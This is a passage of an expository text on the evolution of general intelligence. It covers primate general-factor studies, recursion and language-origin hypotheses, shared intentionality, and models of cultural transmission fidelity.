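Toddlers far outperform chimpanzees on some tasks and only match them on others. If mental abilities evolve separately, the human advantage could come from one or two new skills. If they rise and fall together across species, evolution could have made humans better at almost everything by increasing one underlying capacity, which would fit the smooth-curve interpretation of the gap. Psychologists look for such a capacity using a general intelligence factor, a statistical measure of how strongly success on one mental test correlates with success on others.

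### How a general factor works

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, looked for a general intelligence factor in reports of primate behaviour. They compared 62 species on five kinds of behaviour: extracting hidden food, finding new solutions to problems (innovation), learning from others, deceiving others and using tools. Most of the counts came from a search of more than 4,000 articles spanning 75 years. Well-studied species have more reports of every kind of behaviour, so the researchers adjusted the counts for the number of articles on each species.

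The table shows how strongly the counts correlated across species. A correlation of 1 means that two counts rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| | Extracting food | Innovation | Social learning | Deception | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extracting food** | 1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| **Innovation** | | 1 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| **Social learning** | | | 1 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
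| **Deception** | | | | 1 | 0.58 |
| **Tool use** | | | | | 1 |

All ten correlations are positive, and they average 0.60. A general factor is the weighted sum of the five counts that captures the most variation among species. If the correlations are about equal, its share of the variation is roughly (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n, where n is the number of measures and r is the average correlation. Here that gives (1 + 4 × 0.60) / 5, or 68 percent. Reader and colleagues calculated the share exactly and got 65 percent. Even five unrelated measures would give a share of 20 percent.

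Psychologists write G for a factor among species and g for a factor among individuals of one species. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, introduced the distinction to this field. Either factor can exist without the other. If chimpanzees who are good with tools were no better than other chimpanzees at social learning, and the same held within every primate species, there would be no g. There would still be a strong G if large-brained species were on average better at both skills than small-brained ones. There would be g without G if healthy animals outdid sick ones on every test while each species specialized in a different skill.

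### Comparing species

In 2006, Robert Deaner and colleagues ranked 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species) using published results from nine types of laboratory test, such as mazes and tangled strings. Few genera did well on one type and badly on another, according to Discover's *What are the smartest primates?*, and a single ranking held in more than 80 percent of cases. Great apes came near the top and lemurs near the bottom. Spider monkeys ranked above gorillas, whose brains are more than four times as large. Discover's list puts humans first, although the analysis covered only other primates.

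In *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability*, Deaner, Isler and colleagues (2007) compared the ranking with brain measurements. Overall brain size predicted it best, and the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body, did not predict it. Deaner said in a Grand Valley State University news release that the team had too few species to settle the matter, and that some correction for body size is probably necessary. Without one, he said, the large brains of elephants and whales would be hard to explain.

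The field reports broadly agree with the laboratory tests. For the 18 kinds of primate with both scores, the general factor that Reader and colleagues found accounted for 36 percent of the variation in Deaner's results. Species with a larger neocortex (the main part of the cortex) also scored higher on the factor, and neocortex volume accounted for 55 percent of the variation in scores. Closely related species, such as chimpanzees and gorillas, are not fully independent cases because they share some inherited traits. When the researchers allowed for this, the neocortex figure fell to 19 percent and the factor's share of the variation in behaviour fell from 65 to 53 percent. The size of a species' social group predicted neither its field score nor its laboratory score.

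Reader and colleagues concluded that high G evolved at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. The first three are monkeys, so high G did not evolve only in the line leading to humans.

MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave the same two tests of self-control to 36 species, including birds and other non-primates. In one, animals had to take food from the open end of a transparent tube instead of reaching straight for it. In the other, they had to stop searching where food had been before and go to where they had just seen it hidden. Absolute brain volume was again the best predictor of performance. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but species with larger groups did not. Two tests of one ability cannot reveal a general factor, but the result does not depend on how often people write about a species.

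ManyPrimates, a collaboration of many laboratories, tested short-term memory in 41 primate species and reported in 2022 that scores did not correlate with the social and ecological factors it examined. van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, reanalysed the data and found that scores correlated with total brain size, more strongly when they excluded species with few tested animals. Primate species with bigger brains therefore tend to score better on several kinds of test, but brain size leaves most of the variation in G unexplained.

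### Comparing individuals

The evidence for g within primate species is weaker. In 2010 Herrmann and colleagues analysed individual scores from their 2007 test battery and found no single factor among the chimpanzees. Spatial tasks formed one cluster, and the remaining physical tasks formed another with the social tasks. They found no single factor among the human toddlers either, although adults who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Either the factor emerges later in childhood or a battery with only a few trials per task is too noisy to detect it.

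In 2014, William Hopkins and colleagues reported that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in 99 captive chimpanzees' overall scores on a similar set of tasks. *Genetic Influences on Receptive Joint Attention in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* gives a heritability of about 25 percent for a single social task, following another's attention, among 232 chimpanzees. After the researchers allowed for age, sex, colony and a gene variant, the estimate was 23 percent and only borderline significant. These results show that natural selection could act on chimpanzees' abilities, but not that the abilities share one cause, because two unrelated traits can both be heritable.

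*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) combines 555 correlations between mental tests in animals. The average correlation was 0.185 (95 percent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which means an animal's score on one task accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in another. The researchers consider this weak support for general intelligence.

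By the formula above, an average correlation of 0.185 across five tasks would still produce a factor that explains 35 percent of the variation. This is within the 30 to 60 percent that *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports for animal studies, and close to the roughly 40 percent it reports for people. But human test batteries are often longer, and with ten tests a 40 percent share requires an average correlation of about 0.33, so shares from batteries of different lengths are not comparable.

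Poor measurement could also hide a real g. *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, by Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, found average repeatabilities between 0.15 and 0.28 for animals' scores, where 1 would mean that the differences between individuals stay exactly the same from one test to the next. If two tests each have a repeatability of 0.28, noise shrinks the correlation between them to 28 percent of its true value. An observed correlation of 0.185 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.66. A correction this large is uncertain, partly because the two analyses drew on different studies, but it shows that a low observed correlation is only weak evidence against a high true one.

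*Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023) reports repeated tests of the same apes on five tasks. Four of the tasks gave reliable scores, and the abilities behind those scores correlated with one another. This suggests that some shared ability affects an individual ape's performance across tasks, although five tasks cannot show how general that ability is.

It is also unclear whether g, the general factor among individuals within a species, is the same thing as G, the general factor among species. Woodley of Menie, Fernandes and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence is a source of individual differences between species*, note that researchers find both factors but get ambiguous results when they pool individuals from several species. They suggest that some tests hide the common factor because they are too easy or too hard to distinguish the animals. Two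 members of the team later reported a correlation of 0.918 between estimates of g and G, but only for tests on which both individuals and species varied widely, so the match depends on which tests they kept.

### How separate causes can produce one factor

Even a strong factor need not come from a single mental ability. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the animal studies and judged them consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but said researchers still needed to check whether the statistical factor reflects general intelligence, especially in primates. In their preferred model, a mind combines skills that develop automatically with skills that become automatic through learning.

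Several critics thought that Burkart and colleagues had still read too much into the statistics. Arden and Zietsch (2017) state the objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Kovacs and Conway (2017), in *The evolution of fluid intelligence meets formative g*, treat the factor as a result of the correlations between tests, not their cause. Similarly, a pupil's average grade rises when the pupil gets better at history or mathematics, but the higher average doesn't cause the improvement in either subject.

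The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed a century ago how correlations between tasks can arise without a general ability. Suppose a mind has 100 small abilities, each varies independently of the rest, and every task draws on a random 60 of them. Two tasks will share 36 abilities on average (0.6 × 0.6 × 100), so the correlation between them will be 36/60, or 0.60, which is the average in the table of primate behaviour. One general ability driving all five behaviours could produce the same average, so we cannot use the correlations to distinguish between the two explanations.

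Other causes have nothing to do with how minds work:

- **Research effort.** Chimpanzees attract observers who expect clever behaviour, and adjusting for the number of articles may not remove that bias. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans and capuchins account for 96 percent of recorded primate tool use.
- **Body size.** Large animals tend to live longer and range further, which gives them more chances to do something unusual.
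- **Motivation.** A hungry animal that is calm around people may do better on every laboratory task than a nervous one. This mainly affects g.

Reader and colleagues checked for several of these, and the factor remained when they removed the effect of body mass or brain volume, left out the great apes, or used other corrections for research effort. The link between G and brain size weakened once they allowed for body mass. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* records only whether a species shows a behaviour at all, so a few very high counts cannot dominate. Most social and foraging behaviours still tended to occur in the same species. Bias in the reports is therefore unlikely to explain the whole factor.

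None of these checks rules out Thomson's explanation, or the possibility that evolution enlarges many specialized parts of the brain together. Reader and colleagues accept that distinct abilities could have evolved together. Their evidence counts against the view that each ability evolves independently, but it doesn't show that primates have a single general ability.

### Putting humans on the scale

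Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023), in *The ten-million-year explosion*, measured how G rises with brain volume across 68 living primates, then used that relationship to estimate G for 68 extinct primates from their skull volume. They scored humans the same way. A score of zero is the primate average, and each unit is one standard deviation.

| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | G score | Basis of the score |
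|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthal | 1,404 | 5.31 | Skull volume |
| Modern human | 1,349 | 5.08 | Brain volume |
| *Homo erectus* | 991 | 3.57 | Skull volume |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 460 | 1.33 | Skull volume |
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 1.24 | Observed behaviour |
| Bornean orangutan | 377 | 0.71 | Observed behaviour |
| Tufted capuchin | 67 | 0.37 | Observed behaviour |
| Bonobo | 341 | 0.14 | Observed behaviour |
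| Western gorilla | 490 | 0.02 | Observed behaviour |

The human score is only brain volume in other units, so it does not measure how far humans exceed chimpanzees. Every volume-based score in the table equals the volume multiplied by 0.00422, minus 0.61. For humans, 1,349 × 0.00422 − 0.61 = 5.08. Neanderthals score higher than modern humans only because their skulls were larger.

The line predicts scores poorly even among living species. It predicts 1.46 for the gorilla, whose observed score is 0.02. Guinea baboons and yellow baboons have brains of almost the same size (155 and 163 cubic centimetres), yet they score 0.74 and −0.76. After allowing for kinship, brain volume accounts for only about 30 percent of the differences in G among the living species. The human brain is also 2.75 times as large as the gorilla's, which is the largest in the living sample, so the data don't show whether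 the line holds at human size.

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues found that their scores agreed closely with the Transfer Index, an older measure of how well an animal adapts when the rule for getting a reward reverses. But for extinct species, the Transfer Index is also calculated from skull volume (0.05 × volume − 7.2), so some agreement was inevitable, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Their main finding, that G rose most after the human and chimpanzee line split from the gorilla line about ten million years ago, also depends on the growth of hominin brains.

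More fundamentally, using these scores to argue about returns to intelligence is circular, because they are calculated by assuming that each extra cubic centimetre of brain adds as much G at human size as it does among monkeys and apes. The true human score would be higher if returns became steeper past the size of a gorilla's brain or if humans crossed a threshold, and lower if returns levelled off. Counting human behaviour directly would avoid the assumption, but the count would include what culture contributes.

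Even if G is real among primates, it would be only weak evidence for a core of general intelligence. The factor appears across monkeys, apes and lemurs, and capuchins score higher on it than gorillas. If G measured such a core, the core would be old and widespread among primates, and something else would have to explain why only humans build nuclear reactors. Reader and colleagues similarly warn that human intelligence may depend heavily on language or another ability that other primates lack.

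Better evidence of generality comes from animals that solve problems outside their normal way of life. Rooks use tools in captivity, though they apparently do not in the wild. Reader and colleagues predicted that gorillas, which rarely use tools, could also use them when needed, and observers have seen some wild gorillas do so. Such cases suggest that some ability to handle unfamiliar problems existed well before humans, and that a human core, if there is one, extended it.

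## Language, recursion and shared intentionality as candidate thresholds

Other primates seem to have some general ability to handle new problems, so a threshold in the human line would have to come from something they lack or have only in a weak form. Researchers most often propose recursion, language as a whole, or shared intentionality, which is the ability and wish to share goals and attention with others. Each could make many further skills possible. Whether any of them was a threshold depends partly on whether a weaker version would have brought a somewhat smaller benefit or almost none.

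### Recursion

Recursion means placing one unit inside another of the same kind, without a fixed limit. The sentence "It is raining" fits inside "Ann thinks it is raining", which fits inside "Bob doubts that Ann thinks it is raining". A speaker with a few thousand words can therefore produce an unlimited number of sentences.

Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002), in *The Faculty of Language*, separated language in a broad sense, which includes hearing, speaking and having concepts, from the narrow computing system at its centre. They proposed that this narrow system consists only of recursion and is the only part of language unique to humans. They also suggested that recursion may have evolved for another purpose, such as navigation, number or tracking social relationships. If so, one compact operation could have widened human thought in many fields at once, which makes recursion the candidate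 closest to a core of general intelligence. But they did not infer that recursion appeared suddenly, and they noted that a sharp difference between living species can evolve gradually.

Pinker and Jackendoff (2005) argue in *The faculty of language* that the recursion-only hypothesis leaves out most of what is special about language. Speech sounds, word endings, agreement between words and many properties of words themselves involve no recursion, and the human vocal tract also seems adapted to speech. They think the parts of language evolved piecemeal for communicating complex ideas, and they reject the claim that a partial language would have been useless. They also think language extends thought. For example, the concept of a "week" depends on counting days that nobody can perceive together, and they doubt that anyone could learn it without words. Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky (2005) replied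 in *The Evolution of the Language Faculty* that which parts of language are unique to humans and to language is a question for research, and that there might be none.

### One mutation or several

The linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky made the strongest case for a sudden origin in their 2016 book *Why Only Us*. They reduce grammar to little more than one operation, Merge, which combines two units into a set that can itself be combined with other units. "Ate" and "apples" form one set, which combines with "Ann" to make "Ann ate apples". In their view only modern humans have Merge, and a mind either has it or does not. They conclude that a single mutation produced it, because there was too little time for several. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, explain that this short timescale depends on a "Great Leap Forward" in symbolic behaviour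 between the first anatomically modern humans and a single exodus from Africa about 100,000 years ago. They doubt both the leap and the single exodus. They also object that Merge could have taken several steps to evolve even if, in theory, it has no partial form.

Berwick and Chomsky hold that Merge first helped people think, and that speech came later. In *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), they and two colleagues argue that language is distinct from communication, so the evolution of communication cannot explain syntax. If Merge first aided thought, the mutation could have helped the first person who had it, even though that person would have had nobody to talk to.

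In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020), de Boer, Thompson and colleagues accept these premises for the sake of argument and test the claim about time. A mutation has to arise and then spread to the whole population. Geneticists call its advantage *s*, and carriers of a mutation with *s* = 1 have twice as many offspring as everyone else. In the model, a new mutation spreads to everyone with a probability of about 1 − e^(−2s/(2+s)). This is 49 percent for *s* = 1 but only 1 percent for *s* = 0.01, because chance removes most rare mutations before selection can favour them. A mutation as useful as Merge would therefore have spread easily and in the time available.

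But such a mutation would hardly ever arise. De Boer and colleagues assume that the share of beneficial mutations with an advantage of at least *s* is e^(−30s). They based this rate on a small set of virus experiments and rounded it to make large mutations more likely. Under this assumption, about 5 percent of beneficial mutations have an advantage of 0.1 or more, and one in ten trillion has an advantage of 1 or more. In simulations of a population of 1,500 that had to gain a total advantage of 1, gaining it all in one step was exceedingly unlikely, but nearly every run included a step between 0.1 and 0.4. By a rough calculation, the average successful mutation in this model has an advantage of about 0.07, so about 15 of them would add up to 1.

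Human mutations may not follow the same curve as viral mutations. The result also concerns reproductive advantage, which is different from ability. If Merge at first gave its carriers only 5 percent more offspring, a mutation of that size would not be unusual in the model (e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22), and it could have spread through 1,500 people in roughly 10,000 years. De Boer and colleagues have removed the evolutionary reason for believing in a single mutation, but one mutation could still have added a decisive last step to existing abilities.

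### Nested sequences in monkeys, children and crows

If recursion is all-or-nothing and only humans have it, no other animal should learn to nest one unit inside another. In "The guest the waiter ignored left", for example, the pair "the waiter ignored" is nested between "the guest" and its verb, "left". In earlier animal experiments, subjects could solve the patterns by counting. *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians* (Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using pairs of brackets.

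They trained their subjects to touch four brackets in the orders { ( ) } and { [ ] }. Then they showed ( ) and [ ] together for the first time and rewarded any order. A subject who understood nesting would produce ( [ ] ) or [ ( ) ]. A subject who had learned only that opening brackets come early would produce crossed orders such as ( [ ) ] just as often. Two of the 24 possible orders are nested, so random guessing would produce a nested order 8 percent of the time. *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (Liao, Brecht and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with two carrion crows and is the source of the crow figures in the table.

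| Group | Nested orders | Crossed orders |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 93% | At most 7% |
| Tsimane' adults (an Indigenous people of Bolivia) | 63% | 22% |
| US children aged three to five | 43% | 17% |
| Crows | 38% | 18% |
| Rhesus monkeys, first test | 26% | 28% |
| Rhesus monkeys, after two more training lists | 25% | 10% |

The three monkeys needed an average of 1,368 attempts to learn each training list, and then produced nested orders no more often than crossed ones. After two more lists, which took about 1,800 attempts each, two monkeys favoured nested orders and the third put the pairs side by side. Children had 20 attempts per list to get three out of five right. The study excluded 15 children and 16 Tsimane' adults who did not learn the lists, so the human figures cover only successful learners.

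Part of the remaining gap comes from slips, or unintended choices. Ferrigno and colleagues used a model to estimate that monkeys made at least one slip in 24 percent of trials, compared with 14 percent for children and 9 percent for US adults. Without slips, the children's lead over monkeys in nesting would shrink from 17 percentage points to 10. Children who could repeat longer strings of digits also nested more often, which suggests that memory is one limit. By the same model's estimate, one monkey, Beyoncé, used nesting more consistently than two-thirds of the human participants.

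Jiang, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Production of Supra-regular Spatial Sequences by Macaque Monkeys*, taught two macaques to watch dots flash at several positions and then touch the positions in reverse order. This is also nesting, because the last position seen is the first one touched. The monkeys transferred the rule to new shapes and longer sequences. But they needed 10,000 to 25,000 attempts to get about 60 percent of four-step sequences right. Most five- and six-year-olds learned the rule from five demonstrations. Unlike the monkeys, the children grouped the four positions into two pairs.

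An animal could pass the bracket test without understanding nesting, by starting with the brackets that came early in training and then choosing whichever closing bracket used to follow the last one it had touched. Liao and colleagues therefore tested the crows on three pairs, some of which had held the same position in training, so that these habits would not clearly determine the order. The crows still nested the brackets 31 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent expected by chance. They nested them 65 percent of the time when each pair kept its old position, so they probably relied partly on position. The psychologist Arnaud Rey told Scientific American that most researchers attribute language either to unique capacities such as recursion or to simpler processes such as learning by association.

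Recursive depth is limited in people too. In *Discovery of a Recursive Principle* (2016), only about 40 percent of participants who had practised patterns up to three levels deep handled the first four-level pattern correctly. Sentences rarely nest more than two levels. *The language faculty that wasn't* (2015) attributes even this limited ability to nest to general skills for learning sequences, which people apply to one type of sentence at a time.

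The ability to nest therefore looks like a matter of degree, though people learn it much faster. A defender of the recursion hypothesis can reply that the brackets in these experiments have no meaning. In a sentence, each combination expresses a new idea that can become part of another idea, and none of the experiments tested that.

### How smooth growth could produce a jump in grammar

If memory limits nesting, a larger brain might cross a grammatical threshold without any new organ. In *Toward the quantification of cognition*, Granger (2020) treats the human brain as a precisely scaled-up chimpanzee brain and attributes more than 99 percent of the variation in the size of brain areas across hominids to overall brain size. He looks for the source of human abilities in the kinds of memory that a brain of a given size can support.

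His argument relies on a result from computer science. The simplest abstract machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can check that two symbols alternate, but it cannot match brackets nested to arbitrary depth. Adding a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, lets the machine store each opening bracket and remove the latest one when a closing bracket arrives. With stacks inside stacks, it can also handle some patterns that a single stack cannot, such as Swiss German sentences in which the first noun goes with the first verb and the second noun with the second verb. Each change to the memory lets the machine handle a new class of patterns while the rest of it stays the same.

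Granger places other animals at the level of a single stack at most, and humans at that of nested stacks. He links the human level to loops between the cortex and the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and considers the anatomy behind language consistent with ordinary growth in brain size. On this account, the brain grew smoothly while its grammatical power increased in a step.

The mathematical classes, however, differ only when sequences can be of unlimited length. A machine with enough states and no stack can handle every nested sequence up to five levels deep, and people seldom go that far. A growing memory might therefore allow slightly longer sequences each time, with no visible step. Jiang's macaques also learned to repeat a sequence in its original order, which a machine with a single stack cannot do for sequences of unlimited length. If these short sequences count as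 evidence of a monkey's grammar, Granger's ceiling for other animals is too low. If they do not, the short sentences that people actually produce are weak evidence for nested stacks.

The anatomy is less settled than Granger suggests. An equation can account for 99 percent of the variation among brains of very different sizes and still fail to capture an important difference, such as the fibre bundle between frontal and temporal areas, which extends further in humans.

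### Symbols, signing apes and combined calls

The American anthropologist Terrence Deacon argues that the main difficulty of language lies in learning words, even before grammar is involved. In *The Symbolic Species* (1997), he distinguishes an index, which points to something because the two occur together, from a symbol, which gets its meaning partly from its relations to other symbols. Smoke is an index of fire, and an alarm call can be an index of a leopard. "Tuesday" is a symbol, and pointing can't teach it because its meaning depends partly on the names of the other days.

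Deacon's main example is a pair of chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin, whom Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues taught to use a keyboard of abstract signs. They learned signs for several foods and drinks, a verb for dispensing solid food and another for pouring drinks. At first they combined the signs almost at random, and it took thousands of trials to teach them which combinations were wrong. After that they joined the sign for a new food to the right verb with few errors. Deacon infers that they had stopped relying on separate pairings and started using the relations among the signs.

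This threshold occurs within one learner, who gains little from memorizing pairings until they see the system, after which each new word takes very little effort to learn. Deacon thinks the human brain changed more gradually. He proposes that hominins began to use simple symbols about two million years ago, with great effort and social support, and that natural selection then favoured brains that made symbols easier to use.

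Apes taught by people can learn some parts of language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace taught a chimpanzee, Nim, about 125 signs and reported in 1979 that Nim's combinations stayed at an average of about one and a half signs, whereas children's sentences keep getting longer. Video recordings showed that many of Nim's signs copied what a teacher had just signed. Kanzi, a bonobo who picked up keyboard signs as an infant while researchers were teaching his adoptive mother, did better at understanding. In a 1993 study, he responded correctly to 72 percent of 660 spoken requests, many too odd for him to have practised, while a two-year-old girl responded correctly to 66 percent. The linguist Robert Truswell later analysed the few requests that joined two objects into one unit, such as asking for the milk and the lighter, and found that Kanzi got 22 percent right and the girl 68 percent.

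Wild apes also combine calls more than researchers once thought. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues analysed 700 recordings of bonobos, noting about 300 features of the situation for each, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They found four combinations whose meaning came from their parts. In three of them one call seemed to modify the other, as "good" in "good cook" describes the person's cooking rather than their character. In the same year Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 recordings of chimpanzees in Ivory Coast and found that pairing two calls could add their meanings together, narrow one of them or produce a new one.

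Both teams inferred meaning from the context in which apes made the calls, which does not establish what listeners understood. Neither reported apes building a pair into a longer phrase, as people do when "good cook" becomes "the good cook's brother". But the calls show that combining two meaningful sounds is not unique to humans, so this part of language probably did not begin with a single human mutation.

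### Estimates of when language arose

Spoken language doesn't fossilize, and estimates of its age differ by a factor of about 20. Berwick and Chomsky's account requires language to have emerged shortly before modern humans left Africa. In 2025 Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues argued that it is at least 135,000 years old. They reason that every living human population has language of the same basic kind, so the capacity must be older than the earliest lasting split between populations, which genetic studies put at about that time. Interbreeding weakens this inference, since a later mutation could have passed from one branch to another. Dan Dediu and Stephen Levinson favour about half a million years, partly because they think Neanderthals spoke. Deacon's account would put the first symbols at about two million years ago.

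The older estimates fit a gradual origin, because they leave time for natural selection to improve memory, hearing and vocal control together. A recent date would require most of these abilities to have been in place already.

### Shared intentionality

The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks a new kind of cooperation came before language. He makes this argument most fully in *A Natural History of Human Thinking* (2014).

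1. About 400,000 years ago, early humans came to depend on partners for food, for instance when hunting large animals. Individuals who cooperated badly found fewer partners and ate less.
2. Partners formed joint goals. Each wanted the two of them to succeed together, knew that the other did too, and understood both roles well enough to swap.
3. A joint goal brought joint attention. Both partners watched the same things and knew that they were doing so, while each kept a separate point of view.
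4. Shared attention made pointing and mime informative. Pointing at a tree can mean "climb it" or "the honey is there", and a partner can choose between them by considering the joint goal.
5. In larger groups, newcomers copied these gestures without knowing how they had begun. The gestures became conventions that every member expected the others to know, and language grew out of them along with social rules.

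In 2004 Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello compared how chimpanzees respond to competitive and cooperative cues. Chimpanzees found hidden food when a competitor strained to reach the right container, but did poorly when a helpful person pointed to it, even though the arm movements were similar. Tomasello thinks chimpanzees understand what someone wants but do not expect anyone to share information to help them.

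Other experiments test whether children and chimpanzees form joint goals. In 2006 Felix Warneken and colleagues had an adult play cooperative games with toddlers and with three young chimpanzees raised by people, then suddenly stop. The toddlers often tried to bring the adult back into the game, but the chimpanzees never did. In 2011 Katharina Hamann and colleagues had pairs of children and pairs of chimpanzees pull in a board that gave one partner more rewards than the other. Three-year-olds shared more equally after pulling together than after getting the same rewards without joint work. Working together made little difference to how chimpanzees shared.

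These results do not rule out weaker forms of shared intentionality in apes. The primatologist Christophe Boesch describes wild chimpanzees in Ivory Coast hunting monkeys in different roles, with some driving the prey and others blocking its escape. Tomasello replies that each hunter may simply take the best position still open. In 2006 Alicia Melis and colleagues found that chimpanzees let a partner into the room when a task needed two individuals, and learned to choose the more effective partner. Raphaela Heesen and colleagues reported in 2020 that bonobos tended to return to the same partner after the researchers interrupted their grooming.

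Pointing is also a poor marker of shared intentionality as a whole, because dogs follow it well and nobody thinks dogs are close to having conventions. The toddlers also had the advantage of their upbringing and of partners of their own species, as in Herrmann's comparison. The evidence better supports a strong human tendency to join in than a capacity that apes lack completely.

### Which came first, and whether partial versions paid

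Recursion in private thought doesn't require a partner, so it could have come before speech and cooperation, as Berwick and Chomsky suppose. But Merge, the recursive operation they propose, requires units to combine. Apes have concepts, which might have been enough at first, though a mind without shared words would have far fewer units.

Children's development supports the opposite order. Most children follow and direct other people's attention at around nine to twelve months, say their first words at about a year, combine words before they are two, and start putting one clause inside another later. Toddlers also learn many words by working out what an adult is attending to. This does not prove that evolution followed the same sequence. Some autistic children who show little joint attention still become fluent speakers, so a child who grows up among speakers can learn a language without much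 of it, but the first speakers did not grow up among speakers.

The question of whether language or cooperation came first may also have no simple answer. *How Language and Human Altruism Evolved Hand in Hand* (2022) discusses the linguist Derek Bickerton's argument that it would be remarkable for even one unique trait to evolve in the human line within six million years, and very unlikely for two to evolve independently. If so, a good theory should explain language and human cooperation together. People need to trust each other before they have reason to believe what others say, and complicated cooperation is hard to arrange without language.

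Partial versions of all three abilities would probably have been useful, which makes their evolution easier to explain. A partner who is slightly better at keeping to a joint goal catches more food. Travellers who share a few dozen words can trade, ask for help and warn each other. A mind that can nest only one level deep can still form the thought that someone else knows something. The first step is harder to explain, because a mutation that helps only in conversation does little for its first carrier. De Boer and colleagues found that such a mutation is much less likely to spread than one that helps from the start. The problem would be smaller if close relatives who carried the same mutation could talk to each other, or if the mutation improved the use of signals the group already had.

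If cooperation and language each made further gains in the other more useful, the two could have behaved like Fermi's reactor, with gains fading out while the link was weak and reinforcing each other once it was strong enough. Such a threshold requires neither a large mutation nor an ability completely absent in apes. Nobody has measured the strength of this link at any point in the hominin line, so for now the idea is only a possible way for gradual changes to have produced a sudden gap, not evidence that they did.

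## How accurate copying lets knowledge accumulate

Language, pointing and joint attention all help one person learn a skill correctly from another. Many anthropologists think this was their most important effect. They argue that a group with low transmission fidelity, the chance that a learner copies a skill or idea correctly, loses good ideas before anyone can improve them, whereas high fidelity preserves ideas long enough for later generations to refine and combine them into cumulative culture. Tomasello compares this to a ratchet, which turns forwards but does not slip back.

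A small rise in copying accuracy might therefore have made humans much more powerful without much changing what one person could work out alone. Several mathematical models help show how small a rise could have been enough.

### One skill and one teacher

In the simplest case, one person in each generation teaches a skill to one learner, who copies it correctly with probability p. The skill exists in the first generation, reaches the second with probability p and the third with probability p², so it lasts on average 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) generations.

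| Fidelity (p) | Average life of the skill |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 generations |
| 0.90 | 10 generations |
| 0.95 | 20 generations |
| 0.99 | 100 generations |

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo gives the example of raising fidelity from 0.90 to 0.95, which halves the error rate and so doubles how long a skill lasts. A skill's lifespan increases smoothly with fidelity, with no threshold at which skills suddenly begin to last.

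Complicated skills are more sensitive to copying errors. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) describes how people in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools and ten materials. If a learner must get every step right, then at 95 percent accuracy per step, 49 percent of learners master the whole process (0.95^14), and the skill lasts about two generations. At 99 percent accuracy, 87 percent master it, and it lasts about eight generations.

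### Several teachers

Most learners can watch more than one person. In *One cultural parent makes no culture*, Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) first modelled a large population in which each learner copies a single adult chosen at random. In each generation, the share of people who know the skill is multiplied by the fidelity, which is the probability that a learner copies the skill successfully. At a fidelity of 0.9, the share falls to 35 percent of its starting value after ten generations. The researchers think fidelity that high is rare even among humans.

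A useful skill could offset this loss by keeping the people who know it alive longer. At a fidelity of 0.9, the skill would have to lengthen their time as potential teachers by more than 11 percent to survive, and by 111 percent to stay with nine-tenths of the population. Learners who fail to copy the skill could also discover it themselves, but 47 percent of them would have to succeed to keep it at nine-tenths, and people would hardly need to learn such an easy skill from others.

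If each learner instead tries to copy n adults, the skill persists when p × n is greater than one. A person who knows the skill has n learners on average and passes it on to p × n of them, so this product plays the same role as *k* in Fermi's reactor. The table shows the long-run result for two teachers per learner.

| Fidelity | Share of people who know the skill |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 33% |
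| 0.65 | 71% |
| 0.75 | 89% |

With ten teachers, a fidelity of 0.23 is enough to keep a skill in 90 percent of the population. In small groups, chance eventually removes every skill, and most new inventions disappear almost at once. Even so, Enquist and colleagues found that a small rise in fidelity could turn short-lived skills into "virtually immortal" ones, and that this change was sharper in larger groups.

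A species could also cross this threshold without copying more accurately. If young animals could watch four adults instead of two, the fidelity they need would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Some field studies report that young chimpanzees learn to use tools from their mothers, so part of the difference between humans and chimpanzees may be how many skilled adults a learner can safely watch.

### New skills from old ones

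These models show whether a skill survives, but cumulative culture also requires people to build on it. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) simulated groups that began with two of ten possible basic skills. At each step, the group invented another basic skill, combined two skills, modified one, or lost one. Less useful skills were more likely to be lost. Each simulation ran for 5,000 steps.

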